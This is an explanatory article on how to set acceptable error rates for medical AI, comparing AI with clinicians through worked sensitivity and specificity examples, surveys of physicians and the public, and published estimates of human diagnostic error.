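# What human error baseline medical AI should be held to before deployment

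## The question and the terms it needs

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software trained on data to help diagnose, monitor or treat patients. Some systems read scans, while others use large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that answer open-ended questions in words, to draft clinical notes or give advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of these products as medical devices. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Both AI systems and clinicians make mistakes, and researchers have measured how often clinicians make them. Anyone who uses an AI system on patients therefore has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, of what kind, and whether human performance is the right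 standard.

Radiology staff at Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg University Hospital in Copenhagen spent almost a year planning how to use an algorithm that looks for knee osteoarthritis on X-rays. They tested it against local specialists but did not decide how often it was allowed to be wrong. On the first day of use, a local expert thought it got its first patient wrong. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how sceptical the team became, although the algorithm's 13% error rate in testing was within the 10–14% range of human readers.

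Requiring medical AI to be as good as a doctor leaves open which doctor, doing which task and making which errors. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three classes of heart risk. Their agreement with the adjudicated answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five of the eleven LLMs equalled or exceeded the clinicians' pooled score of 0.52. If that score were the baseline, the weakest clinician would fail to meet it and the strongest would easily exceed it. Several LLMs also made an error that no clinician made, placing a patient two classes away from the right one.

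LLMs now score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, but *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) argues that those exams reflect clinical practice poorly. MedHELM, a testing framework, sorts medical uses of AI into five categories, including decision support, note writing and patient communication. A system could match doctors at tasks in one category and do worse than them in another.

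### Counting errors

In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease. Two readers look at everyone's scan and call each patient sick or well. A false negative is a sick patient whom the reader calls well, and a false positive is a well patient whom the reader calls sick. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom a test or reader correctly calls sick. Specificity is the share of well patients whom a test or reader correctly calls well.

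| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients identified (of 100) | 60 | 90 |
| Sick patients missed (false negatives) | 40 | 10 |
| Well patients cleared (of 900) | 890 | 860 |
| Well patients flagged (false positives) | 10 | 40 |
| All errors | 50 | 50 |
| Overall error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| Specificity | 98.9% | 95.6% |

Each reader is wrong about 50 patients. Reader A misses 40 sick people and Reader B misses 10, but Reader B raises 30 more false alarms, each of which may lead to another scan, a biopsy or weeks of worry. Which reader is better depends on the disease and on what happens to people after a wrong answer.

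The overall error rate also depends on how many people in the group are sick. If only 20 of the 1,000 were sick, and both readers kept the same sensitivity and specificity, Reader A would make about 19 errors and Reader B about 46, though Reader A would still miss 8 sick people and Reader B only 2. If 50 were sick, someone who called every patient well without looking at the scans would have an error rate of 5%. This is why *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of software that classifies recordings of children's breathing, calls for the full table of right and wrong calls. Many of the tests it covers were reported with too few numbers to reconstruct that table.

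The split between the two invented readers also occurs in practice. Cao and colleagues, whose results appear in the systematic review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, compared an AI system with local radiologists on 3,705 cases, 76 of them positive. The AI missed 6 of the positive cases and the radiologists missed 51, but the AI raised 198 false alarms compared with the radiologists' 25. Ranking the two by overall error rate would therefore favor the radiologists, at 2.1% against 5.5%, even though they missed two thirds of the positive cases.

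These figures are estimates, and they are less precise when a study includes fewer sick people. No study determines a test's true sensitivity, according to the EQUATOR Network's reporting guidance, *24. Estimates of accuracy*. Cao and colleagues' 70 out of 76 gives a sensitivity of 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 96%.

Many AI systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. A lower cut-off catches more sick people but also flags more healthy people, so the same software can behave like Reader A in one hospital and Reader B in another. Researchers often summarise performance over all possible cut-offs as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But a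 hospital has to run the system at one cut-off, and the AUC does not show how many sick patients the system will miss at that cut-off.

### Deciding what the right answer was

Counting errors requires a reference standard, the answer that researchers treat as correct. For some tasks, recorded outcomes provide one. The American College of Surgeons built a surgical risk calculator from the records of 1,414,006 patients, which show who died and who had complications. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this calculator with a system that reads photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The system's developers had no recorded outcome to check against, so they used the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists.

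Some evaluations use a weaker standard, the diagnosis code in a patient's chart, and for free text there may be no single correct answer, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains. In dentistry, *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root) cites a label with a sensitivity of only 0.27 against tissue examination. An AI system that agreed perfectly with this label would score 100% while missing 73 of every 100 true cases. The main reporting guidelines would not expose this problem, because they call for a description of the reference standard but not for a statement of whether it is independent of the image the AI system read.

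*Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI's neglect of treatment outcomes, shows how far the choice can change a result. It uses 5,105 examples that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and pairs of clinicians had labelled yes or no. The model and both clinicians agreed on 66.2% of them. If those shared labels were all correct and the model was wrong on every other example, the clinicians would score 87.6% and the model 66.2%. If the model was instead right on every other example, it would score 100% and the clinicians 78.5%. The truth presumably lies between these extremes, but the agreement figures alone are not enough to locate it.

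Lenskjold and colleagues in Copenhagen faced a similar problem. They ask whether an error rate always reflects mistakes, because experts reach different conclusions from the same knee X-ray and specialists still debate whether the diagnostic criteria capture the disease. If AI and people are compared against a panel's consensus, neither can outscore the panel, and when the AI detects real disease that the panel missed, the finding counts as a false positive.

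### The jobs an AI system can do

The harm from a wrong output depends on who acts on it and whether anyone checks it first. An FDA discussion paper published in August 2026 places software on two scales, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One scale runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on an incorrect output.

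Software that sorts cases by urgency changes the order in which clinicians see them. *AI in imaging* reports that 69% of the devices in the FDA's category for such software analyse CT scans of the head for acute brain injury, such as a stroke or a bleed. Under their labelling, they cannot be the primary means of diagnosis, and clinicians remain responsible for reviewing the full images. After a false negative, a clinician still reviews the scan, but only when its turn comes in the ordinary queue, and that delay matters a good deal with a stroke.

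A second reader examines the same image as a clinician and marks anything that deserves another look. An abnormality it misses does little harm if the clinician would have found it anyway. An adviser proposes a conclusion, such as whether a photographed skin lesion is benign or malignant, which the clinician may accept or reject. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a legal analysis, distinguishes this kind of help from partial automation, in which the system makes the decision and prompts a human for input only in certain cases.

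An autonomous device is an AI system whose output people act on without a clinician checking each case. One candidate use is chest X-ray screening, where reported disease rates range from 1% to 20% and radiologists spend most of their time on normal films. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* assesses systems that separate normal from abnormal films without a radiologist's direct involvement. This use depends entirely on standalone performance, which is how well the system does when no clinician changes its output.

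Patients may use chatbots with no clinician involved, and they are less able than clinicians to recognise a wrong answer. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports this concern from the FDA's paper. Advice can be dangerous even when the chatbot takes no action itself. According to the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's examples rank suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low risk and advising whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain as high risk. Sending everybody to the emergency department also counts as a harm.

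A department can use an algorithm for a different job than the one it was intended for. The Copenhagen algorithm was intended to assist a clinician, but the department used it to direct patients with no immediate supervision. A radiologist or a trained radiographer read all the X-rays later. Testing the algorithm as an assistant would not have shown how it affected patients before those readings.

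The accuracy a system needs may vary with its users, even within one job. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulated clinicians who rely on AI advice to differing degrees. To keep errors below 10%, the AI had to be right 89.4% of the time when advising novices on complex tasks, and 80.6% of the time when advising people with ten years' experience on simple ones. The model of reliance came from data outside nursing, so these percentages are less reliable than the finding that the first group needs more accurate advice than the second.

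### Four standards

The strictest baseline is no failures. Some people feel that AI in the consulting room should be close to perfect, whereas doctors are "held to the standard of reasonableness", as the bioethicist Melissa McCradden put it in Fronteras Desk's *A prescription for better AI in medicine*. In the invented group of 1,000, no failures must mean zero false negatives and zero false positives, because a system could avoid every false negative simply by calling everyone sick, which would produce 900 false positives.

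Another candidate is that AI should match clinicians. Researchers usually test this through non-inferiority, which means showing statistically that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. With a margin of five percentage points on sensitivity, a system could miss up to five more of every 100 sick patients than the clinicians did and still pass, provided the study was large enough to rule out a bigger gap. The term is sometimes used for weaker evidence. The review of point-of-care imaging describes one AI system as non-inferior although it found 53 of 56 positive cases where a radiologist found all 56, and correctly cleared 554 of 702 negative cases where the radiologist cleared 612. The P value is .10, which does not establish non-inferiority at the usual 5% threshold. If the test was looking for a difference, the result means only that it did not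 find one.

A stricter possible standard is that AI should beat clinicians. This requires superiority, a statistical finding that the new method is better than the old one. Any such claim has to specify the measure. Cao and colleagues' system, for example, was superior on sensitivity but worse on specificity.

The remaining candidate standard concerns the kind of error. An AI system could meet it while making as many mistakes as clinicians, or conceivably more, if its mistakes did less harm. Lenskjold and colleagues ask the related question of whether people would tolerate an AI that errs as often as humans but on different things. This standard can also count against AI, since a system that matches the average clinician overall might still occasionally make a gross error that no clinician would.

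Some proposals combine these. *Paper to Pixels* summarises a framework by Cabitza and colleagues that would set a minimum acceptable accuracy for each use, based on how critical the task is, how well humans do it and how much error clinical practice can tolerate.

### Compared with whom

Matching, beating and differing from human performance all require a comparator, which is the human performance or existing care against which researchers measure an AI system. Of the 20 studies in the point-of-care review, eight compared AI with the reference standard alone, five with specialists, three with non-specialist doctors or nurses, two with standard care and two with expert panels. The comparator can also be a test, as in one of the studies, which compared AI with a blood test called D-dimer. Both found all six positive cases, but the AI correctly cleared 45 of the 47 negative cases, while the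 blood test cleared 17.

The average clinician can be much less accurate than the best specialist. *A Systematic Review of the Clinical Impact of Implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which an algorithm for endoscopy of the throat and upper airway reached an AUC of 0.926. Clinicians with more than 30 years' experience reached 0.927, and those with more than ten years reached 0.850. It would be truthful to report either that the algorithm equalled doctors or that it outperformed them, depending on the comparison group. *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* criticizes such claims for often lacking specificity and context. An expert panel is another possible baseline, but it pools several opinions, which a patient would rarely get. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported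 that the FDA has asked whether to compare generative AI devices with a panel or with a median clinician.

For AI systems that advise physicians, *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that studies should compare physicians who have AI support with physicians working alone, because that is the choice a hospital faces. Once a hospital has adopted such a system, the clinician working with AI becomes the comparator for any proposal to remove the clinician.

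Another possible baseline is the clinician who is actually available. Chen and colleagues, also in the point-of-care review, found that AI was accurate in 94.3% of cases and triage nurses in 82.4%. A senior specialist might have done better than either, but only if one was there when the patient arrived. Suppose an AI system finds 80 of the 100 sick patients in the invented group. It does worse than Reader B, who might be a specialist in a university hospital, but better than Reader A, who might be the only doctor within a day's travel.

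For some patients, the alternative to medical AI is no care. Without care, all 100 sick patients in the invented group go undetected and there are no false alarms, so the overall error rate is 10%. Nearly any working system would find more of the sick. Whether it is better than no care then depends on how false positives affect the 900 who are well, and on whether the sick can get treatment once the system has found them.

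## What patients and clinicians say they would accept

The plainest demands for medical AI that never fails come from anonymous interviewees. No official or company seems to have publicly made zero failures a condition of using it. For *Insights on the Current State and Future Outlook of AI* (2023), Hummelsberger, Koch and colleagues interviewed 23 AI researchers and health IT experts in Western Europe and North America. One IT expert in Western Europe said that because human lives are at stake "it must work 100.0%", but then put the actual requirement for adoption at 99.5% or 99.8%, which would allow five or two failures per 1,000 cases.

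Other interviewees preferred to measure AI against clinicians. A researcher in North America said that an algorithm with an AUC of 0.94 is not good if clinicians reach 0.96, while one with an AUC of 0.68 is good if clinicians reach only 0.58. By that standard, a system could be wrong quite often and still be worth using. Kuo, Freethy and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, found similarly varied views on the minimum acceptable accuracy when they reviewed 44 studies based on interviews and focus groups. Some participants said that AI should work "flawlessly", but interviews cannot establish how common that view is.

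### A Swedish survey that asked for numbers

In 2025, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden for *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026). Roughly 225 physicians (45%) and 155 members of the public (31%) replied. The questionnaire presented three short cases: sorting patients with chest pain by urgency, doing the same for patients with sore throats, and spotting a heart attack on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Respondents saw the current human performance for each case, then gave the largest number of patients that an AI system should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

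In the chest-pain case, a nurse referred 84 of 100 patients who had an emergency and 66 of 100 who did not. Physicians wanted AI to catch 95 of the 100 emergencies, and the public wanted it to catch all 100. Both groups would allow it to refer 50 of the 100 other patients unnecessarily. The table applies these answers to 1,000 people with chest pain, 100 of whom have an emergency, and adds a system that refers everyone.

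| | Nurse | AI acceptable to physicians | AI acceptable to the public | AI that refers everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred (of 100) | 84 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Emergencies missed | 16 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Others referred unnecessarily (of 900) | 594 | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Others correctly not referred | 306 | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| All errors | 610 | 455 | 450 | 900 |

The public would in effect accept no missed emergencies but would accept 450 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 patients, so a system could be wrong about 45% of these patients and still meet the public's standard. Physicians and the public agree more than the headline figures suggest, since they accept the same number of unnecessary referrals and differ on missed emergencies by 5 patients in 1,000.

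Both groups wanted AI to beat the human benchmark in all three cases. They might have accepted less, since a system of modest accuracy can still be useful if it saves work or gives more people access to care, as *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes in its introduction. But respondents could ask for both fewer missed emergencies and fewer unnecessary referrals, while someone buying or building a system usually has to accept more of one to reduce the other.

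The samples were random, which is unusual in this literature, but most people who received the questionnaire did not return it. The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* acknowledges that the response rate leaves some uncertainty about how well the answers reflect the whole population. It also reports that "many" members of the public want no missed cases, so the 100% in the table summarizes the group's answers and does not mean the view was unanimous.

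Some products already available to the public fall well short of these thresholds. *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* describes a test in which two people entered 14 written emergency cases into several symptom checkers. The checkers recognised 76.9% of the emergencies on average, with individual checkers ranging from 52% to 93%. Even the best would not have satisfied the Swedish physicians, although the cases were different and not all of them involved chest pain.

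### What it takes to miss nobody

Rasmus Arvidsson, a specialist in general practice, told his university that an AI that never misses a serious disease is easy to build: "just make it say that everyone is sick". The Swedish respondents ruled out such a system (the last column of the table) by also asking that it clear half of the patients without a serious disease. The practical test is therefore how many well patients a system can still clear when its cut-off is low enough to miss almost nobody.

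*External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* reports how one algorithm performed in two large European groups of emergency patients with a suspected heart attack. At cut-offs fixed in advance, its sensitivity was 97.6% in one group and 97.5% in the other, so it missed about one heart attack in 40. It could rule out a heart attack in only 14.0% and 19.0% of patients. Combining it with a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, raised the share ruled out in the first group from 14.0% to 32.6%. Unlike changing the cut-off, adding better information can reduce both missed cases and false alarms.

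In one test, physicians with enough information met the Swedish public's standard. In *Acute Coronary Syndrome Risk Prediction Using Portable Cable-Free ECG Device*, a panel of three physicians used each patient's ECG, symptoms and risk factors to judge whether the patient had acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Their consensus had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 54.2%, but few patients with chest pain are assessed by three physicians. A separate panel that saw only the ECGs had a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 61.7%, and its individual readers' sensitivity ranged from 67.4% to 97.7%.

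It can be sensible to accept more missed cases when a disease is rare. *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy From Standard Electrocardiogram* concerns a disease that thickens the heart muscle and affects between 0.2% and 1.4% of people. The algorithm's developers deliberately chose a very strict cut-off. It raised no false alarms in their study but found only 58% of the people with the disease. The paper cites a pooled sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 88% for similar algorithms. If a whole population were screened, that specificity would mean false alarms for 12% of the people without the disease, far more people than have it.

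Suppose a health service screens 100,000 people, of whom 500 have the disease. An algorithm with the pooled figures would find 445 cases and wrongly flag 11,940 healthy people, many of whom would then need a heart scan or a specialist's opinion. The stricter algorithm would find 290 cases and miss 210. If its specificity really were 100%, it would flag no healthy people. A health service with few cardiologists might reasonably prefer the stricter algorithm, which a rule against missed cases would forbid.

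### Why nobody can demonstrate zero failures

Even if a system never failed, no test could prove it. Suppose an AI system has been right about every one of *n* patients. If its true failure rate is *p*, and a failure on one patient does not make a failure on another more likely, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

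(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If a system handles 3,000 cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%. At that rate, it would fail 1,000 times in a million patients. More testing without failures lowers the limit but never brings it to zero.

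The IT expert's thresholds can be tested, unlike the earlier 100%. Demonstrating a failure rate below 0.5% takes about 600 cases with no failures, and demonstrating a rate below 0.2% takes about 1,500. A single failure would raise the 1,500 to roughly 2,400.

When the failure is a missed emergency, only emergencies count towards *n*. If one chest-pain patient in ten is an emergency, a test with 3,000 emergencies needs 30,000 patients. The Swedish physicians' 95% is much easier to check, since about 60 emergencies without a miss would be enough. The same arithmetic applies to the three-physician panel's 100% sensitivity. If the panel had seen 50 patients with acute coronary syndrome and missed none, its true miss rate could still be nearly 6%.

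The calculation also assumes that future patients resemble those tested and that the software stays the same. For this reason, researchers interviewed by Hummelsberger and colleagues wanted each hospital to check an algorithm again on its own patients. The calculation also assumes that the reference standard is right, but an expert panel or a diagnosis code may be wrong.

### Standards that specialists set for AI

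Most surveys of clinicians have asked how AI should compare with people, which avoids having to prove that AI is perfect. In February 2022, Lenskjold and colleagues surveyed staff at a morning conference at the Copenhagen hospital where the knee algorithm got its first patient wrong. They asked how often radiologists and reporting radiographers, and then AI, may make mistakes on knee osteoarthritis. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI. The algorithm's 13% error rate in validation was almost twice their limit for AI and also above their limit for humans, which some human readers exceeded too.

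The difference between the two averages is less certain than it looks. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from humans and 80% from AI. The 80% may well have been a slip or a joke, so there is a good case for leaving this person out. But including them would narrow the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3, and a rough recalculation from the published figures gives a P value of about .07, above the usual .05 threshold. Everyone answered the question about humans first, and the respondents included secretaries and administrative staff as well as people who read X-rays. The survey is useful mainly as a record of how staff in one department felt about a tool they were about to depend on.

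In 2019, Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues surveyed ophthalmologists, dermatologists, radiologists and radiation oncologists in Australia and New Zealand, and 632 completed the questionnaire (*A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 2021). Of these, 64.1% said that AI used for disease screening would have to perform better than the average specialist, and 80.1% said the same of AI that helps a specialist reach a diagnosis. About a fifth of the radiologists and dermatologists, and a tenth of the ophthalmologists, wanted a screening system to perform better than the best specialist.

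Dermatologists held similar views five years later. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 122 of them in Australia in 2024. For AI that supports a dermatologist's diagnosis, 30.3% wanted it to match the best dermatologist and another 22.1% wanted it to be better. Almost no dermatologist could meet this standard, taken literally. For AI used in melanoma screening by non-specialist health workers, the share asking for either was 38%, compared with 52% for AI that supports dermatologists.

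In both surveys, specialists set a higher bar for AI that advises a specialist, who would be there to catch its mistakes, than for AI that screens patients. If they had been thinking only about harm to patients, we would expect the opposite. A likely explanation is that specialists see no use for advice that is worse than their own judgement, whereas a screening tool might replace someone less expert or be used where nobody would otherwise do the screening.

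German surgeons also distinguished between uses, and in this case they were stricter about the more consequential one. In *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, Pecqueux, Riediger and colleagues (2022) asked 161 surgeons to rate how good AI should be on a scale based on years of experience. For screening, 41% wanted AI to be at least as good as a specialist with more than 15 years' experience. For treatment decisions, such as whether to operate, 59% did.

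These samples are weak evidence about specialists in general. The response rate in Scheetz and colleagues' survey was 20.4% among ophthalmologists, 13.2% among dermatologists and 5.1% among radiologists and radiation oncologists. In Partridge and colleagues' survey it was 16.2%. People with strong feelings for or against AI may have been more willing to answer. The questions also compared AI with an average or best specialist without giving an error rate for either. Two respondents who both chose "better than average" could have been imagining very different error rates, and both could have been far from the rates researchers have measured.

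### When accuracy has to compete

People set a high bar for accuracy when asked about it alone. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues weighed it against other things people might want. They used a conjoint survey, in which respondents choose between packages of features and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. The respondents were 1,027 Danish adults, 61.2% of those invited from a consumer panel, and each made 12 choices. Every choice offered three hypothetical hospital AI systems and the option to reject all three.

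| Feature of the AI system | Share of total weight |
|---|---|
| Whether the physician or the system is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How well the decision can be explained | 27.3% |
| Whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% |
| How well it performs compared with a physician | 6.6% |
| Whether it diagnoses or plans treatment | 3.0% |
| How severe the disease is | 1.5% |

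Ploug and colleagues found that, once AI is as good as a physician, Danish respondents would rather have a responsible physician and an explanation than further gains in accuracy. This does not show that Danes hardly care about accuracy. The survey offered three levels of performance: equal to a physician's, somewhat better and significantly better, so no respondent could choor reject a system that was worse than a physician. The weight of a feature in a conjoint survey depends on how far apart its best and worst levels are, and Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have made performance count for more.

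That seems to conflict with the Swedish results, in which matching the nurse was not enough. But the two surveys asked different things. The Swedish respondents could have higher accuracy without giving anything up, while the Danish ones often had to give up something they valued more. The Danish questionnaire also described performance in words, so its respondents never saw how many emergencies a human would miss. People who are told that a nurse misses 16 in 100 emergencies have a reason to want better accuracy than the nurse's.

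Recent polls also suggest people care a great deal about human oversight. The Health Foundation's *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) combined UK polling with a public deliberation exercise. Participants largely supported the use of AI in health care if it was accurate and humans oversaw it. In the United States, 60% of people told the Pew Research Center they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026). *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assumed, as long as a human oversaw it.

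The Pew and Gallup findings are compatible, although one could be read as patients rejecting medical AI and the other as patients welcoming it. Pew asked about a provider relying on AI, whereas Gallup's result depended on the provider supervising it. Hospitals cannot derive an acceptable error rate from either result. Patients' wish for oversight does not settle how accurate the AI should be, because that depends partly on how many of its mistakes the overseer would catch.

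### What people say and what they do

Survey answers are also a poor guide to what people will use. In the Swedish survey, trust in AI was moderate and few respondents reported high trust, yet just over seven in ten physicians had tried chat-based AI tools. Few of them used the tools for clinical decisions. Physicians trusted the chat tools about as much as ECG-interpretation software, even though that software is already a routine part of their work.

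The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 American physicians. Over 80% were already using AI professionally, double the share in 2023. When asked what would help them adopt more of it, 88% said that validation of safety and efficacy was important. These findings can be consistent, because most current use is for documentation and summaries, and a physician can tolerate errors in a draft letter that would be unacceptable in a diagnosis. Still, physicians have adopted AI without any agreed error rate, and a physician's stated standard for diagnostic AI may have little bearing on which other AI tools they use.

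## How often clinicians get diagnoses wrong

The specialists who wanted AI to beat the average specialist had no agreed figure for the average specialist's error rate. The US National Academy of Medicine defines a diagnostic error as a failure to give the patient an accurate and timely explanation of their health problem. This includes a missed stroke, a cancer found six months late, and a correct diagnosis that nobody passed on to the patient.

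Estimates of the annual harm from diagnostic errors in US hospitals have grown as researchers have changed how they look for it. Newman-Toker (2025), in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, traces the estimates from 40,000–80,000 deaths, based on autopsies, to about 250,000 harms of any severity, based on a review of 22 studies. The latest estimate, about 376,000 deaths and serious disabilities, is extrapolated from a single hospital where researchers searched the records unusually thoroughly.

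### Reviewing patients' records

Most diagnostic error rates come from chart review, in which clinicians read a patient's records afterwards and judge whether the information available at the time should have led to the right diagnosis. Because most charts contain no error, researchers often select charts that show a trigger, an event that tends to follow a mistake.

In *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (2014), Singh, Meyer and Thomas searched a year of primary care visits in two large US health systems for those followed within 14 days by an unplanned hospital admission or an unscheduled return visit. Reviewers read records from samples of both groups and of the visits followed by neither.

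| What followed the visit | Visits reviewed | Errors found | Error rate | All such visits | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned admission | 674 | 141 | 20.9% | 1,086 | 227 |
| Unscheduled return | 669 | 36 | 5.4% | 14,777 | 795 |
| Neither | 614 | 13 | 2.1% | 193,810 | 4,104 |

The last column adds up to about 5,126 errors among 81,483 patients, or 6.29%. Since about 80% of US adults seek outpatient care in a year, Singh and colleagues estimated that errors affect 5.06% of all adults annually. Adding missed lung and colorectal cancers from two other studies raised the estimate to 5.08%, or about 12 million people.

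Four fifths of the estimated errors are extrapolated from just 13 errors that reviewers found in the visits in the bottom row. Sampling error alone means the true rate for those visits could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.6%, which would put the rate per patient between roughly 4% and 10%. Reviewers can also be wrong, and if they mistakenly identified an error in one of every 100 visits that had none, nearly half of the 13 would be false.

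The choice of denominator matters just as much. Dividing the same errors by visits instead of patients gives 2.4%. Newman-Toker estimates that Americans experience about 75 million diagnostic errors a year. That estimate applies a 6.3% primary care error rate to visits, but the 6.3% appears to be Singh and colleagues' rate per patient. Using 2.4% would cut the clinic errors in that total by more than half.

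The rate of diagnostic error found in hospitals depends heavily on which patients researchers choose. Andrew Auerbach and colleagues studied 2,428 patients at 29 US academic hospitals who had died or gone to intensive care. Two trained clinicians reviewed each record and found a diagnostic error in 23.0% of patients and a harmful one in 17.8%. They judged that an error had contributed to 6.6% of the deaths. These were some of the sickest patients in the hospital. Jeffrey Schnipper, who worked on the study, said in an announcement from Brigham and Women's Hospital that it does not give the overall frequency of diagnostic errors in hospitals.

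In *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, Dalal, Plombon and colleagues estimated how often harmful diagnostic errors occurred among general medicine patients at one Boston hospital. They sampled 675 of 9,147 cases, including every patient who moved to intensive care after the first day but only 2.4% of those with no sign of trouble. Harmful errors affected 28.5% of the intensive care group, 12.8% of those who died within 90 days, 7.7% of those with complicated stays and 5.7% of those with no sign of trouble. Weighting each group by its true size gave an overall rate of 7.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.7% to 9.8%. This estimate depends heavily on a few cases, since six errors among the 106 sampled patients with no sign of trouble account for more than a third of the estimated total.

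A more recent Swiss study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, found a higher rate. Of 347 internal medicine patients at five hospitals, 52 (15%) had at least one diagnostic error and 43 (12.4%) were harmed by one. The researchers kept reading records until they had found 50 patients with an error, a stopping rule that can slightly inflate the rate.

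Chart review misses errors that leave no trace in the record. Newman-Toker reports that researchers at two hospitals who followed emergency patients over time, partly by telephone, found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events as chart review did. Minor illness is especially easy to overlook. In a trial that Newman-Toker cites, clinicians misdiagnosed more than 90% of patients with benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, a common and treatable cause of dizziness, and most such errors would never show up in a chart.

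Chart review can also overcount errors, because reviewers know how the case ended, which may make the right diagnosis look more obvious than it was. Reviewers often disagree about whether there was an error. In Boston, agreement between pairs of reviewers was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between the pairs' final consensus and an expert panel was 0.87, but reviewers who agree after discussing a case can still be wrong.

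### Autopsies

Autopsy is the strongest reference standard for diagnostic error, though it is available only for patients who died. It lets a pathologist compare the diagnosis made in life with what the body shows. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) uses an estimate from earlier autopsy research that misdiagnosis accounts for about 8.4% of hospital deaths. *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors* cites a broader estimate that 10–20% of autopsies reveal an error whose correction could have changed treatment.

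Few patients who die are autopsied. *Agreement between clinical and anatomopathological diagnoses in pediatric intensive care* cites a recommendation that teaching hospitals autopsy at least 25% of patients who die there, but many autopsy 10% or less. Doctors probably request autopsies more often when a death puzzles them, which would inflate the error rate found in autopsy studies. An autopsy also cannot establish that the right diagnosis would have saved the patient.

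### Reading the image again

Writers most often say that radiologists err in 3–5% of readings, or about 40 million times a year worldwide. Knowable Magazine gave both numbers in 2026 without naming a source. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes the 3–5% to the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who cited it as the average in day-to-day practice. The 40 million is 4% of the one billion imaging studies done worldwide each year.

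Berlin also cited an error rate of 30% for studies that look back at old images. Reports of such high rates go back to the radiologist L. Henry Garland, who began publishing on readers' errors in the late 1940s. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* says that readers in Garland's work misread 33% of the abnormal films, judged against a consensus of experts, and puts the error rate in ordinary practice at about 4%.

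Both rates could be true of the same radiologist. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 films, of which 120 are abnormal, misses 40 of the abnormal ones and never raises a false alarm. Their error rate is 4% across all films and 33% across the abnormal ones. Adding normal films would lower the first rate without changing the second, so the 4% is a poor guide to the share of sick patients a radiologist misses.

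Some of the high rates also reflect hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* lists a 1993 study of women whose breast cancer had shown up on a mammogram. Reviewers saw signs of cancer in 41% of the women's earlier mammograms when they didn't know what happened later, and in 75% when they did. Only the 41% figure approximates what a radiologist could have seen at the time.

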